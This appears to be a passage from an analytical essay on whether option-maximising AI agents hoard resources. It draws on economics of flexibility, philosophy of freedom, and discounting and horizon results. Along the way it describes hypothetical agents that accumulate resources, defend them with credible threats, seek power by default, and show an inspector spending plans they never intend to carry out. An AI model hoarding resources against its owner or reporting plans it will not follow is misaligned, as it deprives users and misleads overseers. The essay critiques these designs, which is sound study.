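The maximum occupancy principle does not predict that the agent will hoard options, because an occupancy agent gains nothing from an option it is certain never to use.

The occupancy agent uses its options for the sake of variety, so it doesn't satisfy the premise that options have value only through their use for some end. Their results matter only if they affect how much variety is possible later. The agent with one token would score just as well by dropping it down a drain as by buying medicine with it. The actions don't even need to have different effects. With β at 0, an agent in front of ten buttons that do nothing earns 3.3 bits each time it presses one at random. Its empowerment from the same buttons would be zero, so on this point empowerment, the older measure, is more sensible.

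A positive β has its own drawback, because it also rewards the agent for variety it didn't choose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room, but those that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they couldn't rely on getting food there.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would not accept that an agent needs a further goal to use its options. On their theory, the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many paths as possible, and food is a means to it. They showed this by varying how much energy the agent could store. It ate often when the store was small, but could ignore food most of the time when the store was large. This may be a good account of why animals play and explore, but it is much less promising as a goal for a machine meant to serve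 people. If an occupancy agent ran a power station and lighting the town made no difference to its future choices, it would light the town on some nights and leave it dark on others. It would still have a reason to gather fuel, because more fuel would let it vary its behaviour for longer.

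## Whether an option that is never used can be worth having

Someone who defends option-maximising can accept that the agent will hoard options but deny that this is a fault. Suppose a miser saves a million pounds and dies without spending any of it. Premise 1 of the objection holds that options have value only through their use for some end, which implies that the money was worth nothing to him. But perhaps he slept better because he could have paid for a doctor, or his neighbours respected him for his wealth, or he liked having it. Unless the premise can deal with such cases, hoarding options doesn't count against the agent.

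### Wealth as a means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that wealth can't be the highest good because people want it only for the sake of something else. He also argues that people can't choose everything this way, since the chain would never end and their desire would be empty. The contemporary philosopher Will Kymlicka similarly thinks freedom matters because of the projects it lets people pursue.

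A pure option-maximiser wants options for their own sake, so its chain of desires ends there, even though spending tokens on a machine that brings in more tokens may look like a case of Aristotle's endless chain. The argument about empty desire shows that an agent must want something for its own sake, but leaves open whether that could be options. Ruling them out requires the separate claim that wealth and similar things are merely useful, which the defender disputes.

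The defender's best-known example comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Mill observes that people first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can become stronger than their desire to spend it. He concludes that money has become part of such a person's happiness. This may be right about the miser, but it means his money's value depends on his being happy to have it. An agent without feelings would get no such happiness from its tokens. Wanting something also doesn't show that it is worth having, since a desire can outlast its reason, as when a retired postman still feels he ought to be up at four.

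### What a menu is worth

Economists have a precise account of why people like to keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick a single item from it later. Ahn and Sarver (2021) illustrate the idea with a diner who doesn't yet know whether she will want salad or steak, and who therefore prefers a restaurant that serves both. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's formula for the value of a menu *A* as

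$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \pi(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here *s* is a taste the diner might turn out to have, π(*s*) is its probability, and *uₛ(x)* is how much she would value item *x* if she had that taste. The formula finds the best item on the menu for each taste, then averages over the tastes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will want something light and a 40% chance that she will be hungry:

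| Menu | Value if she wants something light | Value if she is hungry | Value of the menu in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad only | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Steak only | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Salad or steak | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding steak to the salad menu raises the menu's value from 6.8 to 10. The diner will probably order the salad anyway, but the steak was still worth having when she chose the restaurant. A fire extinguisher that hangs unused on a kitchen wall for thirty years was also worth having. The premise is therefore false if it means that an option has value only when somebody uses it.

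A chance of use is enough to give an option value, and on Kreps's account it is also necessary. If the diner were certain to want something light, both menus with salad on them would be worth 10, so the steak would add nothing. A plate of gravel would also add nothing, because she wouldn't order it whatever her taste turned out to be. But an option measure that counts items would still rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits if the restaurant added gravel to a two-item menu.

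The miser differs from the pure option-maximiser because he might have fallen ill or changed his mind, so there was always some chance that he would spend his million pounds on something he wanted. The pure option-maximiser has no tastes to discover and spends tokens only to protect or enlarge its supply, so it will never use them to get anything else.

### Security and status

Some options benefit their owner even if she never uses them. A tenant with savings can resist a rent increase because her landlord knows she could afford to move. A strong army may deter attacks without ever having to fight. These benefits usually depend on a belief that the owner might use the option. If the landlord learned that the tenant would never move, her savings would no longer help her resist the increase. Status depends less on this belief, since people may admire a rich man even if they are sure he will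 never spend his money.

A pure option-maximiser could get some of these benefits. Its threats to defend itself would be credible, since it is willing to use resources to protect itself. But such threats protect its stock of options, so they are valuable only if those options are. Security and status show that an option can serve an end without anybody exercising it. The tenant's end is to stay in her home.

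### Freedom as good in itself

The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has value independently of the value of the particular things a person is free to do. He compares freedom to money, which people value as a means to whatever they may turn out to want. This part of his case is compatible with Kreps, because the value still comes from possible use, although nobody can say in advance which use. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, attributes to Carter the stronger claim that freedom's value is also independent of any other consequence.

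Pellegrino illustrates the stronger claim with two happy communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where communism is his only option. Rose lives in New York, where she could do many other things but devotes her free time to communist propaganda. Both get what they want, yet many people would say Rose's life is better because it is freer. If so, options she never takes seem to add value to her life.

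*Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) gives a similar example. Ann is so loyal to her government that she would never criticise it. The option of criticising it therefore has no instrumental value for her, but it still seems wrong for the government to take it away. Sher distinguishes the *option value* of a menu, which Kreps's formula measures, from its *access value*, the value of being able to do certain things. It is hard to be sure that Ann's case shows access value, because we may instead be doubting that she would never change her mind, or objecting to the disrespect in removing her right to speak. Neither reaction implies that unused options are good in themselves.

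These intuitions are common. Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options available to others, and an overwhelming majority chose in ways that implied they value freedom intrinsically. This is good evidence about what people value for one another, but it doesn't establish that they are right, and the study concerned the freedom of people, not machines.

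Pellegrino argues that if more options are always better in themselves, then for any set that contains valuable options there is a larger set of worthless ones that is better overall. He calls this the Liberal Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that a valuable option scores 10 points and each doubling of the number of options adds 1 point. Someone whose only option is the valuable one scores 10, while someone with 2,048 worthless options scores 11. A defender of freedom can avoid this by capping the value of freedom or by giving more weight to better options. A pure option-maximiser counts only the number of options, so it would give up the valuable option for two worthless ones.

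Pellegrino explains Rose's advantage differently. He holds that freedom adds no value of its own but is a condition for other things to have their full value. Rose's other options matter because they make her communism something she chose. Unused options can therefore matter, but only alongside one that somebody takes. Rose's freedom would not improve a life in which she did nothing.

### Choosing and refusing

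Gustafsson (2020) explains in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that the philosopher Thomas Hurka values agency, which consists in having an effect on the world and determining facts about it. On this view, unused options can add to a person's agency because the person can reject them. Someone with ten options can reject nine and be responsible for doing so, whereas someone with only the best of the ten can't.

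In the token model, a hoarding agent turns down 100 ways of spending in the first period and more in every later one. That may count in its favour by this standard, but the only fact it determines is how many tokens it has, and Hurka accepts that some gains in autonomy aren't worth seeking. His argument also assumes that the chooser can be responsible for its choices. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, develops this assumption by connecting the value of freedom to the status of a person who can say that this is how she chooses to live. It is an open question whether a program could have that status, and having many available actions doesn't settle it.

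Joseph Raz, another philosopher who values autonomy, thinks options contribute to it only if they are good enough. *Autonomy and Options* discusses his example of a man who has fallen into a pit and has only trivial choices left. Nobody put him there, but he can't lead his life on his own terms, and a thousand more trivial choices wouldn't help him much.

*Autonomy and Options* describes the value of autonomy as "adverbial", meaning that it lies in how people live. Most people achieve autonomy while pursuing something else, such as a career or a family. The paper allows that options nobody takes can still matter. If a man picks what he believes is one of several options and then learns it was the only one, he would judge that his choice had lacked something. But the paper rejects the idea that more options are always better for autonomy, partly because people lead their own lives by making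 commitments, and commitments close off options. A person who had to keep as many options as possible would be unable to marry. Hurka and Raz therefore offer little support for an agent whose goal is to accumulate options, even though both value things other than the outcomes of choices.

### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if it has such value, and shows that they conflict. His example is a person who might have to pay for insurance, go without it or get it for free.

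1. If it is rational to prefer buying insurance and also rational to prefer skipping it, being able to do either offers intrinsically better freedom than having to buy it.
2. A new option doesn't make freedom intrinsically better if every rational person must prefer something already available. Someone who can get insurance for free gains no valuable freedom from being able to pay for it.
3. Adding options never makes freedom intrinsically worse.
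4. If two situations offer only one option each, neither offers intrinsically better freedom than the other.
5. If one set of options offers at least as good freedom as another, and that one at least as good as a third, the first offers at least as good freedom as the third.

Write *B* for buying insurance, *S* for skipping it and *F* for getting it free. By conditions 2 and 3, having all three options offers exactly as good freedom as having only *F*. By condition 3, having all three is at least as good as having *B* and *S*, which by condition 1 is better than having only *B*. Putting these together with condition 5 gives

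$$\{F\} \sim \{B,S,F\} \succsim \{B,S\} \succ \{B\}$$

Here ∼ means "as good as", ≿ "at least as good as" and ≻ "better than". It follows that having only *F* offers better freedom than having only *B*, but condition 4 rules this out because neither offers any choice. Gustafsson concludes that condition 1 is false and that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

An option measure can avoid contradicting itself by breaking one of the paradox's conditions. To compare the count of options with Kreps's value, suppose the person is equally likely to turn out cautious or thrifty. If cautious, she values buying at 8 and skipping at 2. If thrifty, she values buying at 2 and skipping at 8. In both cases, she values free insurance at 10.

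| What she can do | Logarithm of the number of options | Kreps's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy | 0 bits | 5 |
| Buy or skip | 1 bit | 8 |
| Buy, skip or get it free | 1.58 bits | 10 |
| Get it free | 0 bits | 10 |

The count breaks condition 2 because it treats adding the options to buy or skip insurance as a gain, even for someone who can get the insurance free. Kreps's value breaks condition 4 because it ranks free insurance above insurance she has to buy, even though she has no choice in either case. Kreps can accept this, since his formula describes what people expect to get from a menu. A defender who thinks a count of options measures something good in itself has to reject condition 2.

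Hurka would also reject the condition, since refusing a bad option is still an exercise of agency. Gustafsson replies with an employer who gives an employee the additional option of lowering her own salary. She has more options, but it is hard to see anything intrinsically good in them. He also defends the condition with an example about insurance. If someone with one free insurance policy available is offered two more that differ from it in no way that matters, her freedom becomes no more valuable. Making the two new policies worse can't make it more valuable either, so adding two bad options to a good one doesn't increase the value of her freedom.

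Cote restates the argument with oranges and disputes both steps. Choosing among three nearly identical oranges gives a person a little responsibility for what happens. If one orange then rots and another dries out, more depends on her choice, so she is more responsible. Cote points out that people do make irrational choices and can take pride in avoiding them. Cote also notes that on a Humean view of rationality, common in economics, the content of a preference cannot make it irrational, so condition 2 never applies. Gustafsson thinks this result is implausible, because nothing then explains why adding a car with a defective gearbox to a choice of good cars adds no valuable freedom.

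The economist Amartya Sen seems to reject condition 4. He says that if you would have chosen to read *Cymbeline*, an order to read it leaves you less unfree than an order to read a film star's memoirs. Gustafsson answers that this concerns the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which is different from freedom of choice. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, think that such conditions seem plausible together only because people switch between two ideas: a set of options that caters to many reasonable preferences, and a set that calls for a significant choice. Gustafsson replies that the conflict between the conditions returns when the two ideas are combined into an overall value.

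Cote's reply seems to me enough to stop the paradox from being a proof, but it does little to support the option-maximiser. Cote's own measure of the intrinsic value of freedom weights options by how well they let a person take responsibility for her life, so terrible options add very little. Even Cote, who explicitly defends freedom for its own sake, doesn't measure its value just by counting options.

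### Ranking options without knowing the ends

A defender might say that options are good in themselves and that an option measure shows how much of that good an agent has. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a difficulty for anyone who instead justifies such a measure by its usefulness for unknown ends. Tarsney proves that, without further information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations the agent is more likely to choose.

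His proof compares two situations, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In situation B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the other nine at about 8.3%. An easy-to-please agent, happy with anything except one disaster, does better in A because it can avoid the disaster for certain, whereas in B it has a 91.7% chance of avoiding it. A hard-to-please agent, which wants only one of the ten outcomes, does better in B because its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11.1%.

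The agent has 0.152 bits of empowerment in A and 0.133 in B, so an empowerment-maximiser would choose A. If the owner is hard to please, that choice would reduce the chance of success by more than half. Empowerment gives a complete ranking only because its formula fixes the answer to a question that depends on what the options are for.

Even given Tarsney's result, some comparisons of power aren't arbitrary. If one situation offers everything another does and more, it is at least as useful for any goal. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be better placed than almost any other, whatever it wanted. In less clear cases, a defender can choose a measure and call what it measures good in itself, but can't justify all the measure's rankings by what would be useful to an agent with unknown goals.

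### The premise that survives

The premise needs to allow for the fire extinguisher, the tenant's savings and the roads Rose didn't take. A defensible version is that an option is worth having only if somebody might use it for an end other than having options, or if simply having it serves such an end. The end could be a good meal, a secure home or a life a person has chosen for herself.

This version still excludes the view that options are good for any holder, whatever the options are and even if nobody would ever want them. That view is coherent, and Gustafsson's paradox doesn't refute it. But its defenders must count adding gravel to a menu as an improvement, and the main arguments for freedom as an end in itself concern people who choose how to live.

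On the revised premise, a pure option-maximiser's hoard of options has no value for the agent unless the agent can enjoy it, as Mill's miser does. The hoard might be valuable to someone else who could use it, but the agent's score gives it no reason to let anyone do so. Someone who rejects the premise would still have to explain why options should be the agent's only goal. Even Rose, whose life supports the case for valuing freedom in itself, has another goal, since she spends her life campaigning for communism.

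## Adding a discount rate

Someone who agrees that unused options are worthless may still think a designer could easily stop an option-maximiser from hoarding them by making it impatient. A person who would rather have dinner tonight than in a year's time eventually eats, and on this view an impatient option-maximiser would likewise stop waiting and use its options.

Discounting usually multiplies the value of a reward *t* periods away by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With a factor of 0.90, a reward one period away counts for 90% of its size, and a reward ten periods away counts for 35%. Whether discounting makes the agent use its options depends on what it is impatient to get.

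### Impatience for options

The pure option-maximiser in the token model is impatient for a high option score. It starts with 100 tokens that grow by 5% a period, and with discounting it maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t M_t, \qquad M_t=\log_2(1+\text{tokens}_t)$$

Here are the totals for three of its plans:

| Discount factor | Keep everything | Spend half at the start, then keep the rest | Spend everything at the start |
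| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 7.41 | 7.30 | 6.66 |
| 0.50 | 13.46 | 12.47 | 6.66 |
| 0.90 | 72.87 | 63.96 | 6.66 |

Keeping everything ranks first in every row, and would do so at any positive discount factor, because spending still lowers the score in every later period and discounting only shrinks those losses. Even at a factor of zero, the agent would have no reason to spend, because it would care only about its present score, which it calculates before spending anything.

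Discounting changes how a pure option-maximiser trades options now against options later, and impatience can make it spend less. Suppose the agent can buy the 20-token machine described earlier, but only in period 0. The machine doubles the growth rate but takes five periods to pay off. An agent with a discount factor above about 0.79 buys it, while a more impatient one keeps all 100 tokens.

### Impatience for something to buy

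A second agent gains 1 unit of value from each token it spends and nothing from the tokens it holds. If it waits *t* periods and then spends everything, the payoff is worth 100 × (1.05γ)*ᵗ* to it today, since each period of waiting multiplies that value by 1.05 for growth and by γ for delay.

| When it spends | Value today at γ = 0.90 | Value today at γ = 0.97 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 100 | 100 |
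| After 1 period | 94.5 | 101.9 |
| After 10 periods | 56.8 | 120.1 |
| After 100 periods | 0.3 | 625 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, the agent spends everything at once, as the reply predicts. At 0.97, it always gains by waiting one more period, so no spending date is best. If it decides each period by comparing spending now with spending next period, it waits forever and gets nothing. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that fails in the same way, by always holding out for a slightly better reward. Discounting makes the agent in our example spend only if the discount factor is below 1/1.05, or about 0.952, the point at which discounting exactly offsets the growth of the tokens.

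A limit on what is worth buying would also help. Suppose the agent with a factor of 0.97 can gain no more than 1,000 units of value in total. Its best plan is then to save until period 47, spend about 803 tokens, and spend the remaining 197 in period 48. Without discounting, it would have no reason to choose those periods over later ones. In this version of the model, discounting makes the agent spend, as its supporters want, but only because the agent has something to spend its tokens on.

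Discounting also makes the agent neglect distant benefits. Without such a limit, the designer has to set the discount factor below 0.952 to make the agent spend, and a benefit 50 periods away then counts for less than 9% of its size. At 0.90 it counts for about 0.5%. If 100 tokens could buy either 100 cups of tea now or a medicine worth 10,000 cups in 50 periods' time, an agent with a factor of 0.90 would buy the tea. Hutter makes the general point that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Cannell would match an AI system's discount rate to that of people, but that rate might not exceed the growth rate of the system's resources.

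### When a firm stops waiting

Economists have studied a very similar problem, in which a firm must decide when to make an investment it can't undo. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government considering a canal through the Everglades. It can't restore the wetland after building the canal, but if it waits, it can still build later. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

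*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and would make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected $386 in today's money, so the firm should wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the year's lost revenue would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake, and the firm should build at once.

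When the firm builds the factory, it gives up an option worth $386, which Pindyck counts as part of the cost. The firm also counts the factory's earnings, so a profitable enough factory justifies giving up the option. A pure option-maximiser would count the lost option, but it would count the earnings only to the extent that it could use them to get more options.

In a more general version, the value of a project drifts up and down unpredictably and the firm can wait as long as it likes. The firm should invest once the project's value reaches a threshold *V\**. For a project that costs *I*, the threshold is

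$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I,\qquad \beta=\frac12-\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here *r* is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, which measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. The cost of waiting, δ, is the return that investors require from the project minus the rate at which its value is expected to grow. It might represent the rent that a landlord loses each year by not yet having built the flats. With interest at 4% and volatility at 20%, the thresholds are:

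| Cost of waiting per year | Invest when the project is worth |
| --- | --- |
| 8% | 1.4 times its cost |
| 4% | 2 times its cost |
| 2% | 3.4 times its cost |
| 1% | 6.4 times its cost |
| 0.1% | 60 times its cost |
| 0% | Never |

The second row agrees with McDonald and Siegel, who found that for "surprisingly reasonable parameter values" it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The last row is the counterpart of the token-spending agent with a discount factor of 0.97. A factor of 0.90 amounts to a discount rate of about 11% a period, 6 points above the tokens' growth rate, so the agent loses by waiting. A factor of 0.97 amounts to about 3%, which is below the growth rate, so the agent gains by waiting.

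*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) explains the threshold as a compromise between a larger profit and an earlier one. A project might cost 100 and currently be worth 100, with volatility of 20%, a discount rate of 4% and no expected growth. Waiting until it is worth 150 gives an expected profit of 22 in today's money. Waiting for 200 gives 25, and waiting for 300 gives 22 again, because the larger profit will probably come much later, if at all. But if the project's value grew at 4% on average, the same three thresholds would give 33, 50 and 67, and a threshold of 10,000 would give 99. A higher threshold would always be better, so the firm would have no best time to invest.

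Unpredictability makes waiting more attractive. If volatility were 30% instead of 20%, the threshold in the second row would rise from 2 to about 2.8 times the cost. A discount rate that makes an agent act promptly in a stable world might therefore leave it waiting in a volatile one, where good opportunities could still become much better.

### Danger as a discount rate

An agent that might be destroyed has a reason to hurry even if nobody designed it to be impatient. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that a discount factor of γ can represent an agent that has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Similarly, McDonald and Siegel find that a constant chance of an investment project's value suddenly falling to zero has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. In the example with no expected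 growth, a 4% yearly risk of total loss would lower the threshold from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost.

In the token model, the thief has a 10% chance of taking everything. The agent that gains value by spending can expect 94.5 units if it waits one period, so it spends its 100 tokens at once. It would do the same at any risk above about 4.8% a period. The pure option-maximiser still doesn't spend, because a 90% chance of keeping its options is better than having none.

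Danger differs from built-in impatience in that an agent may be able to remove it. The agent that wants to spend can pay the guard 3 tokens, keep 97 and have 101.85 next period. That is better than 100 now, so it hires the guard and waits. Its tokens keep growing even after it pays the guard, so it makes the same choice in every later period. A designer who relied on danger to make the agent use its resources would give it a motive to make itself safe and go on saving. With a built-in discount factor of 0.90, hiring a guard wouldn't make waiting worthwhile.

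The agent may also not know how great the danger is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that a known, constant risk should lead to exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage for every period of delay. People in experiments instead behave as if the risk falls with longer delays, and he suggests this is because they are unsure what the risk is. Suppose the agent thinks its chance of destruction is equally likely to be 1% or 20% a period. Its expected payoff is 94 units if it plans to wait one period and 110 if it plans to wait 20, because if the risk is 1%, it will probably survive all 20 periods and its tokens will have grown by 165%. An agent like this may gamble on the lower risk and wait.

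### Agents that change their plans

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. Lattimore and Hutter call a way of discounting *time-inconsistent* if it can make an agent abandon its earlier plans like this without learning anything new.

They prove that discounting is consistent only if the relative weights an agent gives to future dates stay the same as time passes. If day 31 counts for 90% as much as day 30 when the agent looks ahead from today, it must still count for 90% as much when day 30 arrives. This extends a result by the economist Robert Strotz. When the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, the only consistent method is the geometric one used so far, which multiplies the reward's value by the same γ for each period of delay. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which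 economists often use to describe people, divides the value of a reward by 1 + κ × delay, where κ sets how impatient the agent is. If κ is 1, day 31 counts for about 97% as much as day 30 when viewed from today, but only half as much once day 30 arrives.

Changing plans can stop an agent from ever using an option. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a prize that an agent can take once. It is worth 1/2 in the first step, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on, always below 1. One agent values the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later steps. In the first step, it plans to take 2/3 in the second. In the second, it decides to wait for 3/4 in the third. It keeps postponing in this way and never takes the prize. An agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.97 takes the prize in the fifth step, when it is worth 5/6. It eventually acts because the prize, unlike the tokens,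 can't grow without limit.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) looked for this behaviour in a simulation, described in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. At each step, an agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the small reward sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path collected 33,000, while one that always took the small reward collected 792. The agent knew exactly how its world worked, so if it put off the path, uncertainty about what lay at the end couldn't be the reason.

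With geometric discounting, the agents never departed from their plans. With hyperbolic discounting, the researchers tried eleven values of κ, and one of them, 1.8, produced what they called eternal procrastination. At every step, this agent planned to take the small reward once more and then start along the path, so it took the small reward every time and earned 792.

That number is hard to reconcile with the paper's discount formula. If κ is 1.8, starting along the path at once is worth 1,000/10, or 100, while taking the small reward first is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89. The agent should have set off immediately, so its planning algorithm may have contributed to the result. But the mechanism is sound. If the large reward were 200, setting off at once would be worth 20.0 and taking the small reward first 20.9, so an agent that made the same comparison at every step would never set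 off.

This procrastinator uses an option at every step, so it doesn't hoard, but it keeps choosing a small benefit over a much larger one that it intends to pursue later. In the token model, hyperbolic discounting can also stop an agent from spending at all. If κ is 0.1, the agent that values spending would rather spend 100 units now than 105 next period, which it values at 95. But it values spending everything 30 periods from now at 108. However large κ is, steady growth eventually outweighs hyperbolic discounting, so this agent always prefers spending at some distant date to spending today.

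An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for this. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each step, who each choose the best action given what the later players will do. For the agent that looks only one step ahead, this gives two stable patterns: it is willing to take the prize at every odd-numbered step or at every even-numbered one. It therefore takes the prize at the first step, for 1/2, or at the second, for 2/3, because it knows that if it waited then, it would wait at the next step too.

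## Setting a deadline or a planning horizon

A designer could write an end date into the agent's goal instead of making the agent impatient. Someone leaving a country for good spends her last coins at the airport because they will be useless at home. Similarly, an option-maximiser whose goal covers only the next hundred periods gains nothing by saving options past the hundredth period, so one might expect it to use them before then.

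A *fixed horizon* ends on a set date. An agent whose horizon is the end of December looks twelve months ahead in January and one month ahead in December. A *rolling horizon* stays the same number of steps ahead, so an agent with a twelve-month rolling horizon still looks twelve months ahead in December. A discount factor acts as a soft rolling horizon, since an agent with a factor of 0.95 plans only about 10 to 20 periods ahead, as Hutter notes.

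### A fixed deadline in the token model

Suppose the two agents from the discounting examples now have goals that cover only periods 0 to 3, without discounting. One gains a unit of value from each token it spends. The other is the pure option-maximiser, which adds up its option scores at the start of each period.

| When the agent spends everything | Value to the agent that gains from spending | Total score of the pure option-maximiser |
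| --- | --- | --- |
| Period 0 | 100 | 6.66 |
| Period 1 | 105 | 13.39 |
| Period 2 | 110.3 | 20.18 |
| Period 3 | 115.8 | 27.05 |
| Never | 0 | 27.05 |

The agent that gains from spending waits while its tokens grow, then spends about 115.8 of them in period 3. The deadline makes it spend even without discounting, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0.97 and no deadline would wait for ever.

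The pure option-maximiser also keeps its tokens until period 3, but it has no reason to spend them even then. It counts its options for the last time at the start of that period, so nothing it does afterwards can change its total. It is therefore indifferent between buying medicine, burning the tokens and keeping them.

Theorists usually break ties by convention. Lattimore and Hutter leave them to "some arbitrary rule", and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, suggests taking the choice that comes first in dictionary order. If actions had English names, an agent that valued both equally would burn its tokens rather than buy medicine, because "burn" comes before "buy".

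A designer could instead use the earlier rule that the agent does what its owner wants whenever actions tie. The rule hardly ever applies before the last count, but afterwards it applies to every choice, so the owner could have all 115.8 tokens. This is the best case for a deadline, although the owner benefits only because the designer added a rule about what the owner wants.

The arrangement is also fragile. Hutter points out that designers rarely know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long people run it depends on how well it performs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner will extend the goal to period 4. Keeping everything then adds 1% of 6.94 bits, or about 0.07 bits, to the agent's expected total, while spending everything adds nothing. This breaks the tie, so the agent keeps every token. The agent that gains from spending would gamble on an extension only if it thought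 the chance was above about 95%.

### Ten days of work for a hundred days of holiday

Hutter shows how much a deadline can matter in an example he calls "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for *s* days in a row can then take *s*² days of holiday. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for a day of work. Its best plan is to do all its work in one stretch at the start, because longer stretches give more holiday per day worked.

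| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday | Days of holiday if it alternates two days of work with four off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 72 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,732 |
| No end | Every day | None | Two days in three, for ever |

The longer the agent's life, the longer it should work before it stops, and there is no upper limit on this working period. An agent that plans for an endless life therefore works forever and earns nothing, although it could have spent two days in three on holiday.

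A deadline solves this agent's problem because the agent gets a reward for each day of holiday. Suppose a pure option-maximiser lived under the same rules for 110 days and was scored on the days of leave it had earned but not taken. It would work every day and finish with 12,100 days of leave.

A supporter of deadlines could fairly object that leave counts as an option only if the agent still has time to take it. After ten days of work, the agent has 100 days of leave and 100 days left, so further work adds nothing to its score. A day later, it will have 99 usable days of leave whether it works or rests. It no longer has a reason to save leave, but it has no reason to take a holiday either. The reply assumes that an agent with no reason to save has a reason to spend. That is true of a traveller who wants something from the airport shop, but this agent values only its options.

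### When the end keeps receding

The usual option measures have rolling horizons. Empowerment covers the agent's next *n* actions, and causal path entropy covers the next time τ. The horizon moves forward with the agent, so the agent never reaches it.

Suppose the pure option-maximiser in the token model always counts its options in the present period and the next three. In period 0, it counts periods 0 to 3. Spending after the options in period 3 are counted wouldn't affect that total, so it might plan to spend all 115.8 tokens on medicine then. But when period 3 arrives, it counts periods 3 to 6. Spending everything would now lower its total by 21 bits, so it drops the plan. An inspector who read the plan in period 0 would have seen a planned purchase that the agent was never going to make.

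A rolling horizon can also keep an agent from spending even when it would gain from doing so. In period 0 the agent plans to spend 115.8 tokens in period 3, but in period 1 it plans to spend 121.6 in period 4 instead. It postpones again every period, so it never spends any. Lattimore and Hutter's agent kept postponing its prize for the same reason, as it always looked one step beyond the present. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes such reversals to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. A fixed lifetime avoids them because the end date doesn't change when the agent replans.

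Rolling horizons often do no harm in practice. Lattimore and Hutter observe that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead but seldom postpone like this, presumably because few games reward it. Hutter adds that chess programs give the position at the end of the search a rough score. The number of available moves can sensibly be part of this score, as it is for good Othello players. But the program is trying to win a game that ends, so it gives up available moves when it finds a winning line.

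Hutter also considers a horizon that lengthens with age, since people who are *k* years old seldom plan more than about *k* years ahead. The agent would then get further from the end of its horizon as it aged.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Lengthening a rolling horizon changes which options a pure option-maximiser gathers and how carefully it guards them, but doesn't give it a reason to use them. Salge and colleagues compare horizons in a maze of 10 × 10 squares. With a horizon of one step, the agent considers only adjacent walls, so it can score as well in a tiny room as in an open field. With five steps, scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable squares, and the agent can tell central places from dead ends.

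With 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so every square scores 6.64 bits and no move ranks above another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to act through weaker beings to do anything meaningful. Jung and colleagues had no general rule for choosing a horizon, and used informal trials to find the shortest one that worked in each experiment.

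With a long horizon, the agent is indifferent only between moves it can undo. Suppose a trapdoor in the maze drops the agent into the middle of a cellar of 3 × 3 squares with no way back. With a long enough horizon, the agent scores 6.77 bits anywhere in the maze and 3.17 in the cellar, so it wanders freely but never goes through the trapdoor. With a horizon of one step, it might jump in from a narrow corridor, because it can reach five squares from the middle of the cellar and only three from the corridor. A short horizon can therefore make an option-maximiser give up options by accident. A longer horizon makes it refuse irreversible steps more reliably, and these include most kinds of spending.

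The length of the horizon also affects whether the agent invests. If it can buy the 20-token machine only in period 0, it does so when it adds up its scores through period 9 but not when it stops at period 8.

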